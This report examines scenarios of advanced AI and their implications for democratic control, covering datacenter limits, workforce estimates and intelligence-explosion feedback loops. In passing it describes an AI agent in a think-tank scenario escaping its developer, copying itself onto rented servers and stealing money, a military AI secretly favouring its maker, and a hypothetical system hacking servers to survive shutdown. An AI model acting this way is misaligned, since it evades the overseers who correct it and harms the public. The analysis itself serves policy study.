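# Scenarios of Advanced AI Capability and Their Implications for Democratic Control

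## What the scenarios compare, and what democratic control rests on

Scenarios of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) describe how capable AI systems may become and how much power the people who direct them could then have. At one end of the range, a company runs a large, highly skilled digital workforce, which Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei has called a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", but other people still control the factories, power stations and armies. At the other end, whoever controls the leading system could defeat any government on Earth. Voters, courts and legislatures would face quite different problems in the two cases, so whether advanced AI threatens democracy depends on how advanced it is.

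The scenarios fall into three levels. Datacenter-bounded AI may exceed experts at cognitive work, but it depends on chips, power, factories and people that others control. With nation-scale AI, the controller has economic or military means comparable to those of a major state. AI beyond any nation would let its controller prevail against any state, or against all of them together. Each level describes an AI system together with whoever runs it, so the same software could be at one level in a start-up and at another in a defence ministry. A major government already has a major state's means, but AI might change whether it can overpower its rivals abroad and how much it still needs its own citizens at home.

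Discussions of these levels often conflate three quantities: skill at tasks, resources commanded, and lead over the next actor. "Superintelligence", the usual word for AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work, refers only to skill. A developer whose model designs drugs better than any human chemist could still rent its servers, own no laboratory, need a regulator's approval to sell a drug, and have a competitor that will match the model in two months. Skill may earn money that buys resources, and feedback loops in AI development may turn a short lead into a long one, but each of these steps needs its own argument.

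### Power and its concentration

*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs, 2026) treats power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. The idea comes from the sociologist Max Weber, who defined power as the probability that someone can carry out their own will despite resistance. On this view, power is relative and distinct from resources. A company that doubles its computing capacity while its rivals triple theirs has gained resources but probably lost power.

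Power concentration is a shift of this ability to very few people. Stead and Hobbs set three conditions for the extreme case. First, AI must enable a single actor or small group to acquire economic, political or military power, or power over what people know and believe. Second, that actor or group must use the power to severely disempower a majority of people. Third, the disempowerment must become entrenched, so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A very rich AI company that a court could still break up meets only the first condition.

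That is a high bar, and a country could lose its democracy in scenarios that fall well short of it. In *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Hadshar notes that no single institution today makes all the important decisions, so even seizing a powerful government might leave a few people far from running the world. But the standard that matters to that country's citizens is democratic control, meaning their ability, through elections, legislatures, courts and a free press, to direct, check and remove those who hold power.

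### Three supports

Constitutions set out elections and courts, but people with power obey constitutions partly because of limits on what they can do without other people. Three of these limits matter most.

Rulers need many people's cooperation. A president who wants to ignore a court needs officials to carry out the order, police to enforce it and generals who will stand aside, and any of them may refuse. Heads of state have historically relied on a coalition of military leaders, intelligence services and senior officials who could turn against them, as Stead and Hobbs observe, and company heads have similarly relied on boards and executives. Both also need ordinary staff. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million to run. Hadshar gives these figures to show that somebody had to convince all those people that the work was good, or at least acceptable.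 An AI workforce that simply obeyed would need no convincing, which is why the need for human cooperation comes up so often in discussions of coups.

Citizens' labour and taxes give them leverage over their government. A democratic government has a duty to serve its people, but it also has a selfish reason to do so. Hadshar says happier and healthier people work more productively, pay more tax and are less likely to rebel. Stead and Hobbs also cite people's market power and their role in the armed forces. If AI companies supplied most of a government's revenue and machines did most of the work, the government would still have the duty but would lose the selfish reason. Elections might then give citizens less control, even if they continued on schedule and there was no military takeover.

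Democratic control rests partly on the fact that no single actor can defeat all the others. According to Hadshar, no country earns more than a quarter of the world's GDP and no company earns as much as 1%. A company that defies the law therefore faces a much stronger state, and a state that threatens its neighbours faces opposition from other states. Leading countries and companies have often lost their position to rivals, and Stead and Hobbs worry that a self-reinforcing lead in AI could stop this from happening. The size of the lead matters more here than how capable the systems are, because if several rivals had equally brilliant systems, none of them could defeat all the others.

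None of the three supports is unique to democracies. Almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, according to Hadshar, and their rulers also depend on soldiers, workers and the tolerance of foreign powers. So the supports do not produce democracy by themselves. If one of them failed, democracy would not end overnight, because law, habit and the decency of people in office also offer some protection, but it would depend more on that decency.

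### How scenario writers sort the future

Most published sets of scenarios sort the future by other criteria. *The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, is a good example because it follows each scenario through to a distribution of power. Its five scenarios, each with two endings, vary by the speed of AI progress and the concentration of AI development. Either AI-automated research drives rapid growth towards autonomous, general-purpose agents, or progress levels off into narrower applications. Either a single dominant actor develops the most advanced AI, or several competitors do.

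| Scenario | Course of AI | Who holds power, first ending | Who holds power, second ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Stalls at useful, narrow tools | *A bright winter*: widely spread; cheap models run on phones and laptops | *Decentralised mayhem*: hackers gain from open models, and governments take emergency cyber powers |
| Big AI | Capable agents that still need human oversight | *The agent economy*: large US firms lead, but users can switch to European and community models | *Silicon blackmail*: the US firms can hurt Europe's economy by leaving |
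| Diplomacy | Fast, then cautious after an AI escapes its developer | *Licensed utopia*: treaty states set the limits and a few licensed firms prosper | *Unstable pause*: Washington and Beijing, which keep the best systems off the market |
| Arms race | Fast, inside secret state projects | *Hot war*: two militaries with largely automated command | *Multipolar world*: American, Chinese and European blocs that watch one another |
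| Take-off | Improves itself until it surpasses humans | *The cognitive revolution*: AI systems steer and consult people | *Loss of control*: an AI system with aims of its own |

The Centre for Future Generations says its researchers began with 25 parameters and cut them to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether one developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors. The answers can be combined in 512 ways. The researchers removed combinations that were inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest, and revised the result with about 20 outside experts. They finalized the content in April 2025. They did not assign likelihoods, so the five scenarios are not necessarily equally likely. In the paper version, *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) describe the scenarios' placement on the two axes as approximate.

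Neither axis measures how much power the controller of an AI system has, and the scenarios show that this matters. The agents in *Silicon blackmail* are rather limited and cannot come up with promising scientific hypotheses, yet their owners can seriously damage Europe by withdrawing service, because European businesses have no alternative. In *Take-off*, by contrast, a fictional American company releases a system that could replace nearly every remote knowledge worker, but it has almost no lead because a Chinese rival follows two months later.

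The Centre considered something close to the top level. One of its 25 parameters was "decisive strategic advantage", Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to let one actor achieve complete world domination. The Centre made this concrete as AI that can undermine nuclear deterrence, but left it out of the nine core parameters because it thought superintelligence would probably bring such an advantage anyway. That may be true, but the Centre is inferring resources and a lead from skill, and much of the disagreement about AI and democracy is over whether that inference is sound.

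Elections seldom decide anything in the ten endings, though public opinion sometimes does. In Diplomacy, an AI agent copies itself onto rented servers and takes about $140,000 through scams and thefts. Newspapers cover it, citizens are frightened, and governments agree to limits. In Arms race, only 200 trusted employees and officials know of the American project at the start. Congressional hearings later reveal very little, and protests have almost no effect. AI research automates at the same pace in both scenarios up to 2027. Secrecy largely explains why the public has a say only in Diplomacy, and keeping a project secret requires no great advance in AI. The scenarios are a think tank's fiction and therefore weak evidence for this, but they at least offer a plausible reason not to watch capability alone.

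The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a newer official set written for British policymakers, sorts the possibilities more finely, using six uncertainties: capability, distribution and access, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation. Its five scenarios fall into three capability bands, according to whether AI by 2030 outperforms humans at a minority of cognitive tasks, matches most humans at most of them, or outperforms experts at virtually all. It also gives no likelihoods, but it expects a few large companies to keep dominating the frontier while many capabilities behind it become cheap and common. In the scenario it calls *Transformation Economy*, profits largely flow overseas. Many democracies could be in that position, with voters who can instruct their own government but have no power over the leading AI companies.

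### Where AI stands, and when experts expect more

In December 2026 AI is still datacenter-bounded, though its skill has risen very quickly. The evaluation group METR measures the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete on their own, based on how long each task would take a human expert. The Government Office for Science reports that the length of task AI could complete with a success rate of about 50% rose from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. A few companies still control the physical inputs, and often they are not the companies developing the AI. Stead and Hobbs say that Nvidia had 83% of the AI chip market by value in early 2026 and that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity.

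Some people in the industry think that human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), has already arrived. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president Greg Brockman welcomed journalists to "the AGI era". Pressed on whether this was a formal declaration, he described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Siegler thinks the term has become marketing. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, disagreed with Brockman. According to *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese report of a Financial Times interview, Legg did not think Astra met even OpenAI's own definition of AGI, the ability to do most economically valuable cognitive work.

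Legg does expect a weaker milestone, "minimal AGI", soon. The term means an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. Full AGI, which would cover exceptional feats such as new scientific theories, would follow three to six years later. In September 2026 Legg still gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028. DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, who defines AGI as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, expects it within two to three years, according to *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026).

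A panel outside the laboratories gave much later dates in an April and May 2026 survey, presented in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The survey defines AGI as a system that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system exists before 2100. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, gave 2047 as the year.

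Those years are conditional, so the date by which the experts think AGI is more likely than not to have arrived is later still. Their overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.5 divided by 0.8), sometime between 2050 and 2065.

The panel's dates differ from Legg's partly because its test is much harder than minimal AGI. Definitions probably do not explain the whole gap, because Legg's estimate for full AGI is the early or middle 2030s. The panel also answered before Astra appeared, and its members had been coming to expect a greater impact from AI. The more important limit for democratic control is that all these dates concern skill, so a forecaster could accept Legg's estimate and still think that no company will ever overpower a state.

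### Why the arguments assume obedient AI

Most writing on AI and democracy assumes alignment, meaning that AI systems reliably do what their developers or legitimate controllers intend. Nobody has achieved this for systems far more capable than today's, and some of the evidence is discouraging. In September 2026, the DeepMind researchers Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan described a worrying decline in the transparency of Astra's reasoning, according to 凤凰网.

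There is still a good reason to assume that AI obeys humans. If the strongest systems pursue aims of their own, no president or chief executive holds power through them, and a court order against either would make no difference. The Centre's *Loss of control* ending therefore leaves almost nothing for political theory to discuss. If AI does obey, the political question is whom it obeys. It could give a would-be autocrat the obedient workforce they currently lack. Hadshar observes that some of the dynamics that might let misaligned AI systems seize power might also let the humans who control AI do so. Solving alignment would stop AI from pursuing its own aims, but people could still try to use it to seize power.

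"Aligned" can mean aligned with different people. The Centre's definition of scalable alignment requires that AI systems share their developer's goals. An AI sold to an army could meet that definition while secretly favouring the company that built it. Something like this happens in Diplomacy, where auditors find that a military system keeps recommending strategies that benefit its parent company. A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition that someone has trained into an AI to make it serve a particular person or group. Whoever planted the loyalty can count the AI as aligned even though it fails everyone else who relies on it. Anyone who argues from the assumption that alignment is solved therefore has to say whose intentions the AI follows, which is most of what is in dispute in a democracy.

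## Systems bounded by a datacenter

The best-known description of datacenter-bounded AI comes from the head of a company that is trying to build it. In 2024 Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, defined what he calls "powerful AI". He prefers that term to AGI, which he finds imprecise and full of hype. The system he has in mind has six properties:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics and writing.
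- It can use every channel open to a person working remotely, from text and video to a mouse, a keyboard and the internet. Through these it can order materials, direct experiments and give people instructions.
- It can work alone on a task for hours, days or weeks, and it asks for clarification when necessary, as a good employee would.
- It has no body, but it can operate existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer, and could in theory design new ones.
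- The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, although the outside world may respond more slowly.
- The copies can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do.

Only the first property is about how clever a single copy is. The others describe the copies as a supply of labour by specifying what they can do remotely and unsupervised, how many there are and how fast they work. The list does not include money, land, soldiers or legal rights.

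In January 2026 Amodei repeated the definition in full in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on his own website, and presented it as a security problem. He imagines that a country of 50 million people appears somewhere in the world around 2027. All of them are more capable than any Nobel laureate, statesman or technologist, and they can take ten cognitive actions for every one of ours. He then asks what the national security adviser of a major state should worry about.

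Amodei lists five dangers. The country might have hostile aims of its own. If it follows instructions, terrorists might use its people as mercenaries. A dictator or rogue company might have built it and might use it to dominate the world. Even if it is peaceful, it might cause mass unemployment or extreme concentration of wealth. Finally, the speed of change might destabilize societies in unforeseen ways.

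If AI is obedient, the third and fourth worries matter most for democratic control. But the word "country" is partly misleading, because real countries have farms, borders and armies, and no owner can switch off their inhabitants. Amodei concedes that the analogy is imperfect, but because the geniuses' motives could vary far more than people's do. The analogy also leaves open who rules the country, a question the computer scientist Boaz Barak has raised.

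### From chips to workers

Anyone can roughly check whether a datacenter could hold millions of workers. Language models read and write in tokens, which are pieces of text a little shorter than a word on average. The number of copies that can run at once is therefore:

copies = number of chips × tokens per second from each chip ÷ tokens per second for each copy

OpenAI's datacenter in Abilene, Texas, is a convenient test case. It draws 824 megawatts and has the computing power of about 1,019,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips, according to *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, a database entry from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. The site uses fewer, newer chips. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lists a Meta site where 58,300 such chips draw 129 megawatts and have the computing power of 147,000 H100s. At the same ratios, Abilene would have 370,000 to 400,000 chips. The calculation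 below assumes 400,000.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens 3.4 million recent Nvidia chips could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters that anyone can download. The total would be 20 billion tokens per second if each request contained 8,000 tokens of input, but only 500 million if it contained 128,000, because long documents and coding sessions use more memory and computation. Each user would get at least 35 tokens per second, which is close to the speed of several leading models.

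Kimi K2.6 was not among the best models even in May 2026, and the best ones probably cost more to run. OpenAI charged 7.5 times as much for output from GPT-5.5, and Epoch AI guesses that half of OpenAI's price is profit margin. That suggests GPT-5.5 costs about 3.75 times as much to run, and the last column assumes this ratio.

| Tokens to read per request | Output of one chip (tokens per second) | Output of the whole site (tokens per second) | Copies of Kimi K2.6 | Copies of a costlier leading model |
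|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 5,900 | 2.4 billion | 67 million | 18 million |
| 25,000 | 1,800 | 700 million | 20 million | 5.4 million |
| 128,000 | 150 | 59 million | 1.7 million | 450,000 |

The middle row is probably the most useful, because 25,000 tokens is typical of requests from coding agents. On these assumptions, one existing site could run about five million copies of a leading model.

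Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that people think at about 380 words per minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. That is about 8 tokens per second, so a copy writing 35 tokens per second works roughly four times as fast as a person thinks. Amodei's figure of 10 to 100 times is higher largely because he compares reading and writing speeds. A copy also works around the clock and processes about 3 million tokens a day, so five million copies would equal more than 60 million people.

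That estimate is too high if the AI needs more words than a person to do the same job. Epoch AI therefore also looked at software tasks that take a person one hour, and found that GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on each. At that rate, an eight-hour human workday equals 0.8 to 8 million tokens, and the same site could do the work of only 2 to 20 million people. Epoch AI's own estimate for the whole of OpenAI, using 2025 figures, was equivalent to 7 million workers, with a range of 400,000 to about 300 million.

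These numbers are very rough and cover only work that AI can do. Epoch AI stressed that the AIs it was counting could not fully substitute for people. Still, the quantity in Amodei's definition looks modest, since a single site can already run millions of copies. Whether a site contains a country of geniuses therefore depends almost entirely on what each copy can do.

One site may also soon hold many more copies. Epoch AI finds that the size of the largest AI datacenter has doubled every seven months since August 2024. It expected Meta's Hyperion site to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. At that size, Hyperion could run about 20 million copies of the same leading model.

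### A city's electricity

This workforce needs little power for its size. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* puts San Diego's average use at around 800 megawatts, about as much as Abilene's computers draw. Cooling brings the site's total to roughly 1 gigawatt. That is less than 0.3% of average US electricity use, which is over 450 gigawatts, or more than 4,000 terawatt-hours a year. On the assumptions above, 50 million copies would need nine or ten such sites and about 2% of the country's electricity.

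According to a US Department of Energy report cited in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map*, all US datacenters together, including those that do no AI work, used 4.4% of the country's electricity in 2023 and might use 6.7% to 12% by 2028.

A large state could easily power a country of geniuses, so electricity will not keep the technology small. But the technology is bounded in the sense that the company running the geniuses depends on someone else's grid or gas pipeline. This dependence gives the state a hold over the company, which has nothing comparable to use in return.

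### What it cannot do alone

Chips are the most obvious dependency. The AI systems in a datacenter can design a better chip but can't manufacture it there. If deliveries stopped, the AI workforce could grow only through more efficient software, and it would shrink as hardware failed. Oracle owns the chips that OpenAI uses in Abilene. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, Anthropic runs its models partly on chips owned by SpaceXAI, which also uses the site.

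Physical experiments also limit what AI can achieve. Amodei borrows an idea from economics to argue that extra intelligence helps only until something else runs short, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains nothing by hiring more pilots. Cells take time to grow, animal experiments can take months, and human trials often take years. Many experiments must also happen in sequence because each depends on the result of the last. Particle physicists lack data rather than ideas, so a superintelligence might do little for them except speed up the construction of a bigger accelerator. Some systems are too chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead. Laws and habits also slow progress, and an obedient AI would respect many of them.

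Amodei expects these limits to loosen over time. AI might find ways to do experiments in a dish that now require live animals, or help reform clinical trials. He thinks it could speed up the most important discoveries in biology, such as gene editing, tenfold or more, because a few very talented people make most of them. That is plausible for discoveries that depend on insight, but the tenfold figure is his own judgement.

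Finally, a datacenter cannot hold territory. It has no police or soldiers of its own, so its owners rely on a state for order and defense, and that state can tax the site, inspect it, cut off its power or occupy it. A gigawatt of computing equipment is also harder to move than software, and it is visible in satellite images. Epoch AI uses such images of cooling equipment to estimate how much power these sites draw.

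A datacenter's location determines which government gets this leverage. SpaceX wants to build a campus of up to 6 gigawatts in Cochise County, Arizona. In late November 2026 the state's attorney general was asking the county to delay its vote on the project, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 3 Named for 6 GW Cochise County Data Center* (2026). The vote gave a rural county some power over one of the world's richest companies, at least before construction.

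A community may have little power to stop a datacenter. Schneier and Sanders (2026) report in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* that officials in Saline Township, Michigan, a community of 3,000, voted to reject a datacenter backed by OpenAI and Oracle. The developers sued and forced a settlement that let them build it anyway. Schneier and Sanders add that local campaigns succeed mostly against speculative projects that might never have gone ahead, and that the Trump administration has signalled its willingness to override objections from states. In a March 2026 Gallup survey cited by AIAIAI.FYI, 71% of US adults opposed AI datacenters in their area, but a national government can overrule them, and a company can look for another host. OpenAI is also due to use a very large site in the United Arab Emirates, where American voters have no say and residents do not choose their national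 government in free elections.

Location will matter less if useful AI no longer needs datacenters. Schneier and Sanders think demand for central computing may fall as models become small enough to run on people's own devices. A state would then lose a convenient way to shut AI systems off, but AI companies would probably lose some of their power too.

### The system that never leaves the building

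Is a system still bounded if it stays in one building but hires people, trades, persuades and breaks into computers? A very capable remote worker could do all four, and hiring and trading are ordinary business.

Amodei thinks the lack of a body would be a weak constraint, though he calls it the best counterargument to his claim that a country of geniuses could take over the world if it chose to. He replies that the geniuses could take control of existing machines, such as self-driving cars, or speed up the development of robots. He adds that they might not need any physical presence, since people already do a great deal on behalf of others they have never met.

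The second reply is stronger, but the four activities loosen the bound to different degrees. Hiring leaves the system dependent on people who can quit or call the police, though this protection weakens if the system divides a project into jobs so small that no worker sees what they add up to. Trading makes the system's owner richer, but the money is useful only while banks and courts recognise the owner's claim to it, and a court can freeze the account.

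Persuasion is harder to contain. Officials and voters control the state's leverage, and a system that can change their minds may never need to defend its power supply, because nobody will want to cut it off. Democracies are especially exposed, since people are supposed to win power in them by persuading the public.

Breaking into computers is the only one of the four that takes resources without anyone's consent. If a system copied itself to servers elsewhere, turning off the original would not stop it. But it would still need powerful hardware. The weights of Kimi K2.6, the numbers that encode what the model has learned, take up about 500 gigabytes even when compressed, far more than an ordinary laptop's memory can hold. The system would also depend on other people to power and repair the stolen servers.

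A better test than physical confinement is whether the people and institutions that supply the system could still stop it with consequences they would accept. By that test, the system in the example is bounded at first but becomes less so as more of the economy relies on it. If hospitals and banks could not function without it, a government might have the legal right and the physical means to shut it down but not dare to do so. The system would stop being bounded altogether once its controller could replace the suppliers or force them to cooperate.

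The assumption that AI obeys makes the example easier for the state, because the police can arrest the managers of a company that ordered the hacking. If the system were acting on its own, the state would have to find and shut down every copy.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the outside world will restrain AI for decades. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly but gradually. New methods can appear quickly in a laboratory, but turning them into reliable products takes longer. Adoption is slowest, because people and organizations have to change how they work. Factory owners needed decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because they first had to redesign their factories. Hospitals and other places where mistakes can kill people have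 good reasons to adopt AI even more slowly.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between what an AI can do and how much power people give it. They expect many jobs to consist increasingly of supervising AI. If they are right, legislatures have time to respond, and AI companies will still depend on millions of customers who can say no.

Amodei accepts much of this. He rejects both the idea that AI could transform the world in days and the idea that social obstacles and missing data will make superhuman intelligence nearly useless. He disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor mainly about how fast the obstacles will give way. Amodei imagines powerful AI defeating most diseases within five to ten years of its arrival, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect change to take decades.

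AI use in 2026 provides some evidence for each side, but several figures suggest that adoption is not slow. Epoch AI reports that the number of tokens Google processes has been growing about tenfold a year, and that the estimated total for all providers has grown at about the same rate. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month. Some Apple engineers may reportedly spend up to $300 a day on AI.

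But tokens measure how much text AI models process, and organizations can process far more text without changing much about how they work. Longer requests alone would raise the total. The heaviest users are also software engineers, who work entirely on computers and can often test results quickly, so their usage is weak evidence about adoption in courts, hospitals or ministries. Even among developers, only about 47% used AI daily in mid-2025. Epoch AI also thinks demand may soon exceed what the world's chips can supply. That would slow adoption too, but because of a shortage that money can eventually fix, rather than the human and institutional caution that Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind.

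Their argument seems strongest for the economy as a whole and weakest for AI companies. A developer can use its own model without first persuading a cautious hospital to adopt it. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that AI was already writing much of Anthropic's code and substantially speeding up work on its next models. Slow adoption elsewhere would not prevent that, and it might even mean that a few companies learn to use very capable AI while most governments are still running pilot projects.

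### Does talk of superintelligence distract from corporate power?

Some critics object to imagining countries of geniuses at all. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (December 2025), O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, argued that such predictions are a strategy for gaining power. O'Sullivan points out that the loudest warnings come from people who are building the systems. In O'Sullivan's account, executives who warn of catastrophe present themselves as reluctant but indispensable guardians, a role that requires huge investment and little regulation. Meanwhile, the public pays less attention to a warehouse worker whose every movement is monitored by an algorithm.

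One of his examples is the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. The board had the formal authority to dismiss him, but employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, which funded OpenAI and supplied its computers, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. Altman returned, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. This is good evidence that control over money and computing can outweigh formal oversight even without superintelligence.

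O'Sullivan is less convincing on regulation. He says governments increasingly focus on speculative future systems, and cites a US executive order that placed its strictest duties on the largest models. But President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, almost a year before the essay appeared, which suggests that fear of superintelligence was not driving American policy.

Schneier and Sanders made a similar case in July 2026, with more attention to elections. They call the concentration of wealth and power in AI companies the greatest existential risk facing society. In a Democratic congressional primary in New York, political groups linked to Anthropic and OpenAI spent millions of dollars on opposite sides of the AI safety debate. Schneier and Sanders think both companies gained anyway, because both benefit when people believe their products are so powerful that controlling them is the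 world's most important problem. They think the companies talk about safety more for marketing than out of principle.

The two writers are also wary of focusing on datacenters. US companies are spending about $750 billion on them this year, but the market for business software is about twice as large, and AI companies hope to capture the value of whole industries. Disputes over datacenters may benefit these companies by keeping attention away from how their products will affect teaching, medicine and law.

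A reasonable reply to these critics is that a prediction's commercial value is little evidence of whether it will come true, since people can have a selfish motive for saying something true. The predictions also do not always flatter the companies. Amodei includes a rogue corporation among the actors that might use a country of geniuses to seize power, and he counts the radical concentration of wealth as a danger even if the country is peaceful. His interest in how people see his company is a good reason to check his claims against evidence from people who do not share that interest, but not a reason to ignore the claims.

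The critics are right about the present, however, and their argument fits datacenter-bounded AI particularly well. A company needs money and lawyers, not a superhuman system, to sue a township or fund a candidate, and AI can bring in a lot of money long before it can defeat anybody. The critics' proposed remedies are also fairly ordinary. *Separating AI’s Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (Schneier, 2026) asks for adequate taxes on profits, strong antitrust enforcement and companies that pay for the environmental damage they cause, and says these reforms are not specific to AI.

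Those remedies all assume that the state is stronger than the companies and willing to act against them. While AI is bounded by its datacenters, it is fairly safe to assume that the state is stronger, and the main doubt is whether governments are willing to act. Anyone who wants to rely on taxes and antitrust law in the longer run therefore has to ask a question that the critics find distracting, which is whether the companies' systems could become so powerful that even a willing government couldn't enforce those laws.

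## How AI could outgrow its datacenter

A datacenter might stop depending on outside suppliers if AI could improve AI and, later, build chips, power stations and robots. An intelligence explosion is rapid, accelerating AI progress caused by AI improving AI. An industrial explosion is rapid growth in physical production caused by AI and robots building more robots and factories. These two explosions are the main reason to think a datacenter-bounded system could become a nation-scale one.

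In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine that far surpassed people at all intellectual activities could design even better machines, because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. This would lead to an intelligence explosion only if the machines became better at design faster than further improvements became harder to find, though Good thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

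### Three feedback loops

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, splits Good's idea into three loops. (Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI.)

In the software loop, AI systems find better training methods, produce better training data and use the same hardware more efficiently. The next model is then better at this research. To close the loop, AI must take over the work of all the researchers and engineers at a leading AI developer. The main delay is training a top model, which takes about three months, although fine-tuning an existing model is much quicker.

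The chip technology loop requires AI to do all the research and design at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, a Dutch firm that makes the machines for printing chips. Existing factories would then produce better chips, which would run better AI, which would design better chips. This loop is slower because it takes many months to fit new technology into the factories and then make enough of the new chips to matter.

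In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run the chip factories. They also have to mine and transport the raw materials. More factories make more chips, which are used to train better AI, which designs better robots. A new chip factory takes years to build.

| Loop | Work AI must take over | Main delay | Chance that the loop alone accelerates | Room before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
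| Software | All AI research and engineering | Months | About 50% | About 12 orders of magnitude |
| Chip technology | All research and design of computing hardware | Many months | About 65% | About 6 orders of magnitude |
| Chip production | All labour for building and running chip factories | Years | About 80% | About 5 orders of magnitude |

The last column measures effective compute, which is the amount of computing a developer would need to get the same result with unchanged software. Software that halves the computing needed for a task doubles effective compute. Each order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 12 orders of magnitude are a factor of a trillion.

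Forethought expects AI to automate the loops in the order of the table. Software research is done entirely on computers, and AI companies have plenty of data about how their own staff do it. Chip researchers work at other companies, often learn their trade from a master, and need physical experiments. Factories need advanced robots, and robotics has advanced slowly relative to the rest of AI. Because the earlier loops would keep running when later ones started, the chance of acceleration and the room for growth both increase with each loop. Software and chip technology together have a 75% chance of accelerating and 18 orders of magnitude of room, while all three loops together have a 90% chance and 23 orders of magnitude.

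Those percentages are conditional on AI having already taken over the work in question, and they exclude regulation, war and other human obstacles. So a 50% chance that a fully automated software loop would accelerate is a much weaker claim than a 50% chance of an intelligence explosion.

The estimates of how much room remains for growth are rougher still. Forethought guesses that the first AI to match top human experts will need 10^29 arithmetic operations to train, whereas a person learns with the equivalent of about 10^24. Matching human efficiency would thus give five orders of magnitude of improvement, and Forethought adds seven more for methods better than the brain's. The five have some basis in biology, but the seven are close to a guess, and Forethought says its uncertainty is very wide. For chips, it thinks current technology has about two orders of magnitude of improvement left,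 and raises that to six by supposing that engineers approach a known physical limit on the energy that ordinary computing requires. Chip production could grow by five orders of magnitude using energy captured on Earth, and by another nine if people or machines captured all the energy the sun emits.

If capabilities keep rising with effective compute as they have recently, 12 orders of magnitude of software progress would produce about four jumps like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. That gain is large but finite, so even a successful software explosion would eventually stop.

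### When progress speeds up

A feedback loop doesn't always cause an explosion. For decades, better computers have helped engineers design better computers. According to Forethought, a loop accelerates only if doubling its input more than doubles its output.

For software, the input is research work and the output is efficiency. Suppose a company has a fixed number of chips and AI does all its research. Whenever its software becomes twice as efficient, the company can run twice as many AI researchers. But the easy discoveries come first, so the next doubling of efficiency requires more work than the last one did. Let *r* be the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research input doubles. Then:

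time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2

The term 2^(1/*r*) is the growth in the work required, and the 2 at the end is the growth in the workforce. Davidson and Tom Houlden have put *r* at 1.2. At that value, the next doubling takes 1.78 times as much work, but with twice as many researchers it takes 11% less time. If *r* is 0.8, the next doubling takes 2.38 times as much work and, even with the doubled workforce, 19% more time.

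Small differences compound. The table supposes that the first doubling after full automation takes three months.

| Value of *r* | Work for each doubling, compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.78 times | 1 month | 19 months |
| 1 | 2 times | 3 months | 30 months |
| 0.8 | 2.38 times | 14 months | 6 years |

Ten doublings make about a thousandfold improvement, or three of the 12 orders of magnitude. In the top row, the tenth doubling takes less time than training a model does today, so the delay in the loop would start to matter unless the AI also found ways to shorten training.

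Nobody knows *r* well. Davidson and Houlden's range runs from 0.4 to 3.6, so Forethought gives only even odds of acceleration even though the central estimate is above 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) relies on a different analysis, by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, which found central values between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed at those levels and nothing else slowed research, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. Chan and Winter's many co-authors include people from OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as Davidson, so their paper is not an independent check on Forethought.

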